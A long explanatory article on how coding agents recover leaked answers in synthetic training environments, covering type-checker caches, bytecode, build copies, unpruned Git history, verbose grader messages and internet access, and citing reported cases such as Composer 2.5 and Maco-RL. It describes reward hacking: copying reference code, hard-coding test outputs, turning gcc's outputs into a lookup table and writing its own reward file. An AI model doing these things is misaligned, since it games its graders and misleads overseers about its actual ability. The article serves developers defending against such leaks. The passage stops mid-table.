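# How coding agents find leaked answers in synthetic training environments

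## What is a synthetic coding environment, and what does its reward measure?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, usually a shell and a file editor, and works on software with little human help. Developers start with a model that can already write code and train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, an automatic procedure scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

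This kind of training needs a very large number of tasks, each with its own way to score the result. Developers make many of these tasks from existing software. They take a working codebase, remove or break something in it, and ask the agent to restore or fix it. The result is a synthetic coding environment. The environment includes everything the agent can reach during the task (files, installed programs, the network, and the instructions), as well as the grading procedure.

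Code that a developer deletes from a codebase may remain elsewhere in the environment, and an agent that finds it can pass the tests without working out the feature itself. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a post by the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a model that did this during training. The mechanics of a single training step explain why training would encourage this.

### One training step

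In an invented example, somebody has removed a function from a small Python library for dates and times. The function converted durations written as text into seconds, so "1h30m" became 5,400. The agent's task is to write the missing function, and the task description gives its name, input and output.

A language model only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot act on its own. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) calls the ordinary, non-learned code around the model the harness, and the model operating within it the agent. The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies, perhaps with a request to list the files in a directory. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the history and sends the whole history back. This repeats until a reply contains no tool call. The full record of the attempt, including reasoning, commands, outputs and edits, is called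 the trajectory, or rollout. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Xiaomi, allowed each trajectory up to 500 turns and about half a million tokens (word fragments).

When the agent stops, a verifier scores the outcome, and that score is the reward. The verifier is usually a set of tests, which the agent often never sees. Ye and colleagues keep their tests out of the container while the agent works and add them only for grading. The reward is 1 if the submission passes and 0 otherwise.

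The last step is the update. The algorithm compares the rewards of a group of attempts at the same task (32 in the work of Ye and colleagues) and adjusts the model's weights to make what the better attempts did more probable. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same cycle for an earlier model, in which the agent attempts a sampled problem several times and the weights are updated according to the quality of the solutions. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the company's platform has capacity for hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments.

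Real rewards can include more than a pass or a fail. Cursor also rewards coding style and good communication, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the attempt. Only the correctness part matters for leaked answers.

### Tests in place of judges

Such an environment has two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail at the start and must pass at the end. In the duration example, one of these calls the missing function with "1h30m" and expects 5,400, so it fails at first because there is no function to call. Pass-to-pass tests cover features of the library that were left intact, such as printing a date. They pass at the start and must keep passing, so they catch an agent that gets the new function working by breaking something old.

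Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced this scheme in *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of 2,294 problems from twelve Python projects. They began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and selected merged ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing. A median of 51 further tests per problem check that older functions still work. Scoring is all or nothing, so a partial fix gets the same score as no usable patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out.

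A test suite can grade code without human graders. Gui gives this as the reason why reinforcement learning on such environments scales. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the developer's first open model, mentions more than 100 million attempts over four weeks of training in coding and several other fields, or about forty attempts a second. No staff of programmers could read that many, let alone grade them consistently.

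The main alternative to running a test suite is a learned reward model, a second trained model that scores the attempt. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, call this model a "verifier", while most later work on coding environments uses that word for the tests. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built both kinds of verifier and compared them by using each to pick the best of several candidate patches. Their learned model takes the task, the trajectory and the final patch as input. Its score is the probability it assigns to "yes, this is correct", divided by the combined probability of yes and no. Their test-based scorer runs a set of generated tests and the project's existing ones. The tests often failed to separate good candidates from bad ones. The learned model separated them better, but its scores also varied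 with style and with the agent's stated reasoning, which are not evidence that a patch works. Either method alone levelled off at 42 to 43% of problems solved on a version of SWE-bench, and a combination of the two reached 51%.

When answers leak, what a grader takes as input matters more than its accuracy. A model that reads the whole trajectory at least has the agent's steps in its input. A test suite runs only the finished code, so its result doesn't depend on how the agent produced that code. The leaks that researchers and developers have described in coding environments mostly concern tests.

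### Three ways of making a task

One way to build an environment is to roll a repository back to before a known fix. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym this way, with 2,438 tasks from the pull requests of 11 Python projects. The agent starts from the base commit, the saved version of the project from before the fix, and receives the text of the issue that the fix resolved. The fix's tests serve as the verifier. Getting old versions of software to run again is laborious, and the project took about 200 hours of human work. For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues started from commits, which are far more common than pull requests with an issue attached. They generated fail-to-pass tests where a commit had none, and had a language model write the task description from the code change and the failing tests. This gave them 8,135 tasks.

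The second method leaves the project at its current version and injects a bug. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) first get a project running with its tests passing. Then they have a language model rewrite a function with a mistake in it, use a script to remove a condition or swap an operator, or combine several small bugs into a larger one. They run the test suite on each damaged version and keep only those in which at least one previously passing test now fails. A language model then writes a plausible bug report. This produced roughly 50,000 tasks from 128 projects for only about $1,360 and 20 hours of one author's time. The method overlaps with the rollback method, since in one of their techniques a model is told to undo an old pull request inside the current version of the code.

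Feature deletion goes further and removes a whole working feature, which the agent must then rebuild. To create a task in Cursor's version, an agent receives a codebase with a large set of tests and deletes code and files so that a specific testable feature disappears while everything else still works. The motive is partly to make problems harder. Cursor writes that its model came to solve most of its training problems during training, so the company had to find and create harder ones. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

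Removing a feature cleanly is hard because functions in real software depend on one another. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in detail. The procedure runs a test file that exercises the target feature and several that do not, and records which functions call which. A language model marks the functions that belong to the feature. Starting from these, the procedure follows the recorded calls and removes each function it reaches unless the unrelated tests also used it. The stripped codebase must then pass all the unrelated tests and fail all the tests for the feature, and restoring the removed code must make every test pass. FeatureBench is a benchmark, but the paper suggests using its environments for training too. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of its problems, compared with 74.4% of those in SWE-bench, an older benchmark.

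CodeMidas applies the idea to training. An agent reads a codebase, picks a function or command with observable behaviour, removes its core and edits the remaining code into a sensible starting point. Another agent writes the tests by running the original code on chosen inputs and turning the recorded behaviour into checks, leaving out anything the task description does not require. Each task is then run in six fresh containers, and the tests must fail in the two with the stripped code and pass in the four with the original restored. Ye and colleagues produced 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages, with a median reference solution of 142 lines. After training on them, Xiaomi's model rose from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, an outside benchmark, so the tasks teach skills that carry over to other coding work.

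In all three methods, the answer existed before the task did. The later fix, the function before somebody broke it, and the deleted feature are all finished code that was once part of the project the agent is given. Developers need to keep this code because they check that a task is solvable by restoring it and confirming that the tests pass. The agent isn't supposed to have it, so developers have to remove every copy the agent could reach, including those in the project's version history, and it is easy to miss one.

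A task can be created without a pre-existing solution. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) have language models invent a software project, divide it into tasks, and write empty function stubs and tests before anyone has written the solution, so an agent that searches the disk finds no old implementation. However, when they extend the method to rebuilding a library, they blank out an implementation that an agent has already generated, so those tasks do have a prior answer.

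In the main experiments of these papers, Pan, Jain, Yang and their colleagues let agents attempt the tasks, kept the trajectories that passed the tests, and trained a model to imitate those. They did not use reinforcement learning, but their method is about as exposed to leaks, because a trajectory that passed by using a recovered answer would also get through the filter. The tasks have since been used in reinforcement learning too. Reflection AI drew its initial pool of candidates from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, along with tasks bought from vendors and its own feature-removal pipeline.

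### What the reward leaves out

A reward of 1 means that the final code behaved as the tests required on the inputs they covered. Developers use it as a proxy for two stronger results they want, a correct solution and a model that has become better at producing correct solutions.

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward by a route that the task's designer did not intend. The problem is older than coding agents. Amodei and colleagues listed it among the concrete problems of AI safety in 2016, and Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described a collection of examples in 2020 under the name "specification gaming". According to Gui, it happens because the reward specifies only part of the objective, so training reinforces behaviour that satisfies the reward but violates the designer's intent, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

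In coding environments, it helps to separate two forms, evaluator tampering and solution leakage. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes the tests or the grader, or gets them to accept code that doesn't do the task. It may edit or delete a test, hard-code the expected outputs for the test inputs, or make the program exit early with a success signal. In solution leakage, the agent leaves the grader alone and obtains an existing answer instead of working one out, for example by finding an old compiled copy of the duration function and reconstructing the source from it.

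Tampering and leakage call for different defences. To guard against tampering, developers can separate the agent from the grader. Zhu and colleagues overwrite the test files with the originals before grading. Reflection AI extracts the agent's patch and tests it in a separate environment, so changes the agent made to its workspace do not carry over directly. Neither step addresses leakage, because the patch still includes any solution the agent recovered, just as it would include one the agent wrote itself.

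Better tests do not catch leaked answers either. Developers can add tests when a suite lets wrong code through, and Reflection AI has agents look for such gaps by writing deliberately faulty solutions. But the code that an agent recovers is typically the reference solution or something close to it. Tasks enter the pool only if their reference solution passes the tests, so a stricter suite would pass the recovered code as well.

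### Eight attempts at one task

The effect on training is a matter of simple arithmetic. A common algorithm for this work is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* paper. It scores each attempt against the others in its group. In the plainest version, the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

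Suppose the duration task is hard and the agent attempts it eight times. In seven attempts, it tries to write the function and gets some detail wrong. In the eighth, it comes across a leftover copy of the deleted code, restores it and passes. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, so their average is 0.125. The successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each of the others has 0 − 0.125 = −0.125.

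Leaving aside the safeguards that practical versions add, the update raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote in an attempt, in proportion to that attempt's advantage. The search through old files, the command that opened the right one and the work of reconstructing the source all become more likely. So does any pointless remark, because the same advantage applies to the whole trajectory. The seven honest attempts become slightly less likely, including one that may have been a single character away from correct. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so the recovered function is of no further use to the model, but the habit of looking for such files could carry over to the next task.

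If one of the seven honest attempts had also succeeded, the average reward would have been 0.25, and both successes would have had an advantage of +0.75. The algorithm would have strengthened writing the function and finding the leaked copy by the same amount.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.33 (treating the eight attempts as the whole population), so the advantages become roughly +2.65 and −0.38. In a group where four of eight attempts pass, the division turns ±0.5 into ±1. The division therefore raises the weight of a lone success from 1.75 to 2.65 times that of a success in the evenly split group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes this tilt toward questions that nearly every attempt gets wrong or nearly every attempt gets right. A task that is too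 hard to pass except on the rare occasions when an attempt finds a leaked answer is one such question. Ye and colleagues leave out the division. Cursor does too, but the reason it gives is that when all attempts in a group are equally correct, dividing by a tiny standard deviation exaggerates small differences in behaviour.

Without the leftover file, all eight attempts would have failed, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the task. Developers try to remove such tasks in advance. Ye and colleagues, for example, keep only tasks that a strong model solves only some of the time, because uniform results may indicate a defect or the wrong difficulty. A leak that agents find only occasionally produces the same mixed results, so this filter alone would let the task through. Gui came across this subject by selecting tasks with high reward variance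 and reading what the models had done on them.

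## What did Composer 2.5 find, and why was deleted code still recoverable?

In May 2026, Cursor gave two examples of reward hacking by Composer 2.5 during training. In the first, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data in code without running it. The model worked out the cache's file format and recovered a deleted function's signature, the line that gives the function's name, its arguments and often their types. In the second, the model found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party API, the classes and methods that an outside library offers other programs.

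Cursor's account is one paragraph in a product announcement. Cursor attributes the problem to the scale of its synthetic task creation, a 25-fold increase over Composer 2 (it does not give the number of tasks). It writes that the model found more sophisticated workarounds as it became more capable. The company discovered both cases with "agentic monitoring tools". It does not describe these tools, but they are presumably AI agents that read the records of training attempts.

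Cursor does not disclose most of what readers would need to judge how serious this was. It does not say how often the model did such things, which type checker had written the cache, whether either attempt passed its tests and earned a reward, or what Cursor changed afterwards. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the AI education site deeplearning.ai, notes that the company also did not name the model that generated the tasks. The article lists cleaning up remaining artifacts as a step in making a task. Cursor's own post does not mention this step, and if Cursor did clean up, it missed at least the type-checking cache.

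In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that raise its reward there. The two published cases are not evidence for this, because a model can open a cache file without knowing whether its environment is real.

### Why the files outlive the code

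Programming tools produce extra files from source code, such as caches, compiled code and packaged copies, mostly to save time. One example is mypy, a widely used type checker for Python, although Cursor doesn't say it was the one involved. By default, mypy stores type information in a folder called `.mypy_cache` so that it can skip unchanged parts of the program on the next run. It writes this cache even when the user has turned off the mode that reads it.

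Keeping such folders can save time. LangChain is an open-source framework for building applications on language models. Its developers saved about a minute per run by preserving the folder between automated checks, in a change titled *Cache .mypy_cache across lint runs*.

Deleting a function from a source file doesn't change the files that tools generated from it earlier. Those files keep the old content until the tool that wrote them runs again, when it will usually ignore or overwrite them. Whether a particular leftover survives therefore depends on which tools run between the deletion and the agent's first command.

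When a program imports a module, Python compiles it and saves the result in a folder called `__pycache__`. At the next import, Python normally compares the source file's size and modification time with those recorded in the compiled file. If they differ, it recompiles the source and overwrites the old version. So if a task builder removes a function from a file and then runs tests that import that file in the same container, Python replaces the compiled version that still contains the function. The old version survives if the builder deletes the whole source file, because then nothing imports it any more. It also survives if a different version of Python wrote it, because each version saves under its own file name.

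A type-checking cache is harder to erase by accident. Test suites import the code but don't usually run the type checker, so running the tests to confirm a deletion leaves `.mypy_cache` unchanged. This may partly explain why such a cache turned up in Cursor's training, though the company doesn't say why.

The usual checks on a finished task, such as those of FeatureBench, do not catch these files either, because a leftover cache doesn't affect test results. They would not catch even a complete copy of the source unless it was somewhere Python looks when it imports code. In that case, the feature's tests would pass when they should fail, and the builder would notice.

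Version control can also hide the problem. Projects normally configure Git, the standard version-control program, to ignore caches and build output, so a person or an agent who checks a deletion by looking at Git's list of changed files will not see them. The agent that later attempts the task can still find them with ordinary commands. For instance, a recursive text search for the name of a missing function can look inside hidden folders and will report a match in the cache.

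### What remains of one deleted function

What an agent can learn from a leftover file depends on the format. The invented duration function from the previous section makes the differences concrete. Suppose that its file originally contained this code:

```python
def parse_duration(text: str, default_unit: str = "m") -> int:
    """Convert a duration such as '1h30m' to seconds."""
    # Old config files wrote bare numbers and meant minutes.
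    seconds = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}
    total = 0
    for number, unit in re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms]?)", text):
        total += int(number) * seconds[unit or default_unit]
    return total
```

The function treats a bare "45" as minutes unless the caller chooses another unit. A task builder now deletes the function. The table lists what an agent could learn from each trace that might remain. The Java row assumes that someone had also written the function as a Java method with two arguments.

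| What remains | Names and types | Logic | Comments and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, if the agent can see them | The function's name and some ways of calling it | None, only expected results such as 5,400 for "1h30m" | None of the original's |
| Type-checking cache (mypy) | The name, both argument names, all types, and the fact that `default_unit` is optional | None | None |
| Compiled Python file | All names, usually the type annotations, and the default value "m" | All of it, as low-level instructions | The description in triple quotes, usually. The comment is gone |
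| Java class file | The method's name and all its types. Argument names depend on compiler settings | All of it, as low-level instructions | None |
| Stale build copy | Everything | Everything, as source code | Everything |

**The type-checking cache.** An older revision of mypy's source code, from when the cache was in JSON (a plain-text data format), shows exactly which parts of a function it saves. They are the function's short and full names, its argument names, a code for the kind of each argument, the type, and some flags. A comment in the source explains that the developers leave out the full argument records to save space. Shortened, the entry for the duration function would look roughly like this:

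```
{".class": "FuncDef",
 "name": "parse_duration",
 "arg_names": ["text", "default_unit"],
 "arg_kinds": [0, 1],
 "type": { ...two strings in, one integer out... }}
```

The 0 marks a required argument and the 1 an optional one. An agent could tell from this that `default_unit` has a default value, but not that the value is "m". The entry contains nothing about the function's body. When mypy loads the entry, it creates a function with an empty body, because checking the code that calls a function requires only its signature.

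The cache keeps a value only when a programmer declares a constant as final and gives it a simple value, such as a number or a piece of text. For example, if the duration function's code had defined a final constant for the number of seconds in an hour, 3,600 would still be in the cache. This can matter because, for some functions, a few constants are the hardest part to guess.

Cursor writes that its model reverse-engineered the cache format, which suggests the format was less readable than JSON. Mypy's cache would fit that description from version 1.20, which switched to a binary format by default and began storing the cache in a database. This doesn't establish which type checker was involved, because a model might also need some work to interpret a JSON cache, and other type checkers have their own formats.

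mypy's binary cache format isn't hard to decode. According to a note in its source code, mypy puts a tag before each value to identify its type, and stores text as a length followed by the text's bytes. Function and argument names are therefore still legible in the raw file, and an agent can infer much of the structure around them. Recent versions of mypy also include a tool that exports individual cache files to JSON. An agent with one of these versions installed could use the tool instead of reverse-engineering the format, though it might have to extract the files from the database first.

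A compiled Python file has to contain the function's logic, because Python runs the program from it. The file holds instructions for Python's interpreter and the names and constants those instructions use. For the duration function, these include the search pattern, the numbers 3,600 and 60, and the names of local variables such as `total`. Compilation removes comments and formatting.

Much of this is readable without any special tool. A compiled file from mypy's own code, opened as text, shows the class name `FileSystemCache`, method names such as `set_package_root`, an argument type, the path of the original source file, and the description "Start another transaction and empty all caches." The instructions in between are unreadable as text, but Python's standard library can print them in a readable form, and a capable language model can write equivalent source code from the listing. The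 compiled function also still runs if the modules it depends on are present. An agent could load it and compare its own version with the original on any input, a more thorough check than the hidden tests would provide.

The Java compiler turns each class into a class file containing bytecode, the instructions that the Java virtual machine runs. The file must record the name, argument types and return type of every method, because other classes use this information to find the methods they call. The compiler includes the names of arguments and local variables only under certain settings. A decompiler can usually turn bytecode back into Java that resembles the original, though it may have to invent variable names and cannot recover comments.

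Java libraries are usually distributed as archives of these class files, so a Java project with outside dependencies has a lot of third-party bytecode on disk, which it needs to compile and run. This makes Cursor's Java case harder to interpret than its Python one.

Packaging tools often copy a project's source files into a separate folder before bundling them for distribution. In Python projects, this folder is commonly `build/lib`. If the task builder deletes a function from the main source folder but overlooks the copy in the build folder, the agent can restore the function with just a copy command.

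### Interfaces and implementations

To use a function, other code needs to know its interface, which consists of its name, its arguments, and what it returns. The implementation is the code that runs when the function is called. The type-checking cache in the example reveals only the interface, while a build copy reveals both.

In both cases Cursor describes, the model recovered an interface. It found a function signature in the cache and reconstructed an API from the bytecode. Cursor does not report that the model recovered the body of a deleted function in either case. The class files would also have contained implementations, so the model may have taken more from them than the post mentions, but that is a guess.

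A leaked signature helps an agent more when the task description is less complete. Hidden tests call a function by its exact name and with particular arguments, so an agent that has to guess these can write good code and still fail. In the duration example, the task description already gives the name, the input and the output, and the cache adds only the optional argument `default_unit`. Knowing that argument would make the difference between failing and passing if a hidden test used it and the description left it out. In that case the task would arguably be defective too, since the agent couldn't work out the right name through programming skill. If the description lists every argument, the signature adds nothing. Either way, the agent still has to write the function, so some of the reward is for real work.

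In the Java case, it is unclear from Cursor's phrase "a third-party API" whether the task had removed the library's source code or the library was an intact dependency that the project needed. If it was a dependency, the bytecode was not a leftover, and removing it would have broken the project. It is debatable whether decompiling it was cheating, since programmers sometimes decompile a library when its documentation is poor. The Python case is clearer because Cursor states that the function had been deleted and the cache was a leftover.

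### Copied implementations in Maco-RL

Other developers have found agents taking complete implementations. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen family on a mixture of coding, terminal and office tasks. One part of the mixture, CodeWorld, adapts the FeatureBench method to produce training tasks. The agent has to build a feature across several files from a requirements document. Under one sample prompt, the agent has to match every specified interface, so a leaked signature would have been of little use in that task.

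In a CodeWorld task, the model found the missing implementation in `build/lib` and copied it into the folder where the feature belonged. In another case, during an evaluation on FeatureBench rather than training, the model recovered the target code from a parallel source directory, a second folder with its own copy of the project's code. The recovered code produced import errors in its new location, which the model then fixed. Fixing them took real programming, but much less than writing the feature the task had asked for.

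Zhang and colleagues also list two places that a task builder could easily overlook. One is wheel archives, the standard installable packages for Python, which are zip files that normally contain the source. The other is the cache of Conda, a package manager that keeps copies of the packages it has installed. If someone installed the project itself as a package in the container, the deleted feature may still be there in full, and the agent could read it without decoding a special format or decompiling anything.

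Unlike Cursor, the team gives figures for one early training run. Agents recovered existing implementations in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Taken together, the two percentages imply that an attempt with a recovered implementation was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without:

$$\frac{0.4284 / 0.1233}{0.5716 / 0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

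This is a correlation, and the leaky tasks may have differed from the others in difficulty. But it is consistent with copying being much easier than building the feature. The tasks were hard. A related, faster model failed all eight attempts at 2,566 of the 3,122 CodeWorld tasks that the team used it to screen.

The way the team chose tasks for training could have made such leaks more influential. Its sampling scheme favours tasks that the model has solved but cannot yet solve reliably. Among tasks with at least one success, the weight of a task with success rate $p$ in its latest group of attempts is

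$$w = \exp\left[-\frac{(p - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right]$$

A task that the model solves in two of eight attempts has a weight of 1, and a task that it solves every time has a weight of about 0.011, so the model trains on the first about 90 times as often. This weighting is meant to make occasional successes reliable, but a task that the model passes only when it happens to look in `build/lib` can get the same high weight. If the early run used this scheme, the leaky tasks would have kept recurring until the model found the copy nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues later removed the build artifacts, installed copies and parallel directories that they had identified.

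## Where else can an environment leak its answer?

Zhang and colleagues also had to remove fixes from version history. In an early experiment, their model looked up the commit that had fixed the bug in a SWE-bench task about Django, a Python web framework. It then changed the function and checked the result. Answers can also be in edits that a task builder never committed, in other files on disk, in the environment's messages to the agent, or on the public internet.

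Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) found all of these problems in one audit of training environments. In *Avalon-M1*, they trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents across 147 environments. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for reward hacking and broken grading. In 60 environments (41%), the environment had returned some form of the reference answer to the model. They put 14 environments in a separate category, where agents could recover solutions from places such as version history or the web, or could change files that the grader relied on.

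The 147 also included tasks such as betting on cricket matches, so the 41% is not a rate for coding environments. The counts cover only the problems the team noticed and repaired.

### Version history

Git stores a project as objects, and Gui describes four types. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree represents a folder and maps names to blobs or other trees. A commit points to one tree, which gives a complete snapshot of the project, and records the author, a message and the commits directly before it. A tag attaches a name and a message to a commit, often to mark a release.

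Branches and tags are also references, which are names that point to a commit. An object is reachable if Git can get to it by following links from a reference. Each commit links to its predecessors but not its successors, so following links from an old commit never leads to a newer one.

Suppose the duration function had a bug in March, a developer fixed it in April, and somebody builds a task from that fix in June. The usual method is to clone the project, which downloads its history up to June, and then reset it to the March commit. The files now match the March version, and the current branch's ordinary log ends there. But the reset moved only one reference, and the April fix is still on the disk. The clone also records where the original project's branches pointed, so the fix can still be reached through the June version's history. If the project made a release in May, its tag leads to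 the fix too. Git also keeps a reflog, a record of where each reference used to point, which includes the position before the reset.

Deleting all these names makes the commit unreachable but doesn't delete it. Unreachable objects stay in the store until Git's garbage collection prunes them. By default, pruning skips recent objects, and in a newly built environment every object may be recent. An agent can therefore list the store's contents directly and look for a commit that no reference points to. Gui saw models try this when the named references had produced nothing, but Gui had pruned the test environment's store, so there was nothing to find.

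The best-known case concerns SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had checked for solvability. *Repo State Loopholes During Agentic Evaluation*, a 2025 report on the project's issue tracker (issue 465), described agents that found fixes in later states of a repository. In one attempt at a task about pytest, a Python testing tool, the model found that the bug was already fixed in later versions and set out to apply the same fix. The benchmark's preparation code was supposed to hide later commits but missed some.

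After this report, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, searched its own evaluation logs for the same behaviour. It found some attempts in which Claude Opus 4 viewed later commits, but none in which the model saw the fix for its task. In one attempt, the model searched the commit log for a number from the tests and found a later commit that changed related tests. Even when the history contains the fix, an agent still has to find the right commit among what may be thousands.

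SWE-bench's maintainers responded by removing later history from the benchmark's images, the ready-made file systems from which evaluators start their containers. They did further clean-up in early 2026. Jain mentions both repairs in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for Cursor, and adds that Cursor's own copies of the images predated the first repair. Copies downloaded before that repair still contained the leak.

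Related benchmarks also left later commits where agents could find them. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built its images removed later history from Python projects only. For the other languages, it removed the link to the online repository but left the commits that the clone had already downloaded. Agents could take a pull request number from the task description and search for the matching commit. After the researchers removed the later commits, none of the eight models they tested scored higher than before.

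The AI company Poolside found the problem when one of its models improved by 20% over a weekend of training on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, traced the jump to unpruned history and then found the same flaw in two more benchmarks, Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench. SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but rebuilding them with the benchmark's own code would have brought the leak back.

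The flaw matters more in training, where a model is rewarded for copying a leaked fix. Zarov and colleagues found that SWE-Gym and OpenSWE, another collection of training tasks, both cloned each project's full history, including the upstream fix. The researchers now rebuild each repository so that no commit, reference or reflog entry leads to anything after the task's starting point.

History from before the base commit is usually harmless in this kind of task. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, includes rules for distinguishing it from leaked history. A commit that appears in the ordinary log of the current branch is from the past. A commit is a leak if it is later than the base commit, changes the same files as the reference solution and cites the same issue number as the task. The issue number alone can be misleading, because the task and the commit message may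 take their numbers from different systems. Nothing has leaked if code matching the reference solution was already in the starting files, which can happen when the fix only moves it.

There are exceptions, as *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) shows with a test case whose history the researchers had left in place. The bug was a regression (an old problem that had come back), and its description mentioned the earlier issue's number. The agent searched the log once for that number and inspected the commit it found. According to the paper, even an older commit to a different file may already contain the answer to such bugs. Removing everything after the base commit would not have prevented this kind of leak.

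### Edits without a commit

When a builder makes a task by injecting a bug or deleting a feature, the answer is in an earlier version of the code than the one the agent receives.

Git can compare the files on disk with the most recent commit. If a builder's script edits a file without committing the change, the most recent commit still contains the working code, and the comparison shows what the script changed. Zarov and colleagues found this in SWE-smith, where the agent could see the injected bug in the comparison and restore the original file with one more command. For a deleted feature, the comparison would show every line the agent is supposed to write.

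An agent could easily find this leak by accident. Programmers routinely make this comparison to review their own edits, and an agent that does so before submitting would see the builder's change mixed in with its own.

If the builder commits the damaged code, an agent can still find the working code one commit back in the ordinary log. Cutting off later commits doesn't remove the working code, because it is in an earlier one. One remedy is to delete the history and start a new one with the damaged code as its only commit. The builder also has to check other branches. In 519 of the 2,698 MiMo coding tasks that Zarov and colleagues used, the finished implementation was still on the main branch.

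### Files on the disk

To confirm that a task is solvable, a builder puts the reference solution in place, builds the project and runs the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of models trained partly on CodeMidas tasks, notes that this can leave traces of the solution behind. Besides the caches and compiled files from the previous section, the report lists build logs, verifier outputs and leftover patch files. A patch file lists the lines a change adds and removes, so a leftover one can be the complete answer. A build log reveals less, perhaps the names of the files that the compiler processed.

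When AI agents build the tasks, they leave working files behind. Ye and colleagues remove these files before training, along with the project's original tests for the deleted feature, which show how the feature should behave.

Hidden tests end up on the disk because the grader needs them at the end of the attempt, and it is convenient to put them in the container from the start. In several of the environments that Zarov and colleagues audited, the agent could reach these tests while it worked. The team now adds the tests only after the agent submits its work, puts them in a randomly chosen folder, and deletes them after grading.

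A test file rarely contains the solution, but it does list exact inputs and expected results. If the duration function had to reject the text "abc" with a particular error message, an agent that had read the test could produce that message for "abc" alone without writing a general check. Jain describes a similar case from an evaluation, in which an agent obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error text they expected.

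Answers can also be in places that have nothing to do with code. CAISI evaluates models on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. The agency discovered that someone had accidentally included one of these strings in a task's configuration file, and that agents had found it there.

Some programs on the disk are needed for the task but also give away the answer. In environments built by Zarov and colleagues, agents wrote a C compiler from scratch and earned rewards for compiling test programs correctly. The container included gcc, an existing C compiler, because the environment used it for the last stages of turning code into a working program. One agent ran gcc on the available test programs and stored the results in a table inside its own "compiler". To defend against such tables, the environment graded agents on copies of the programs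 with different names and spacing. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247 points, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

Leftover files can also make evaluator tampering possible if the agent can write to a file that the grader trusts. Zarov and colleagues found a test runner that read the reward from a file the agent could create itself. An agent that wrote a passing reward there would need neither a solution nor a leaked answer. CAISI also distinguishes leaked answers from tampering, using "solution contamination" for access to information that improperly reveals the answer and "grader gaming" for exploiting a gap in the scoring.

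### The environment's own messages

Some environments include the answer in their replies, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. Zarov and colleagues call this reference leakage and identified it in 60 environments in their audit. It was the most widespread form of reward hacking they found, ahead of recoverable solutions and unsafe graders, which affected 14 environments.

The most common source of leaks was text that developers had written to be helpful. SWE-rebench V2, another collection of tasks from real repositories, responded to every failed submission with the name and result of each hidden test. Programmers tend to give tests descriptive names. If one of the duration tests were named `test_bare_number_means_minutes` and marked as failed, the agent would learn both what the function must do and which part of its attempt was wrong.

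Other leaks came from the way a harness passes results to the model. A tool's result often contains extra fields for the developers' records, such as the expected answer. If the harness converts the whole result to text and adds it to the conversation, the model receives those fields too. Environments also show the agent error messages so that it can correct a mistake and try again, and a message that quotes the expected answer would leak it. Zarov and colleagues changed their environments to report only correctness, scores and counts.

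The task description can also leak the answer, because the model that writes it has often seen the solution. When a pull request has no usable issue attached, Xiaomi has a language model write the description from the reference patch and the surrounding code. Xiaomi instructs the model to leave out implementation details that could reveal the answer. A builder can't simply withhold the patch from the model, because the description has to specify the behaviour that the tests require.

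### Sources outside the environment

If a task comes from a public project, its answer is usually public too. Builders often leave the network open because installing a project's dependencies requires it and because some tasks need downloads while the agent works. *MiMo-V2.6* describes five ways agents used that access in tasks from well-known Python projects. The pattern names in the table come from that report.

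| Pattern | The task | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Install and read | pytest: repair imports of a configuration file that failed on Windows | Installed a newer release of pytest and read its source code |
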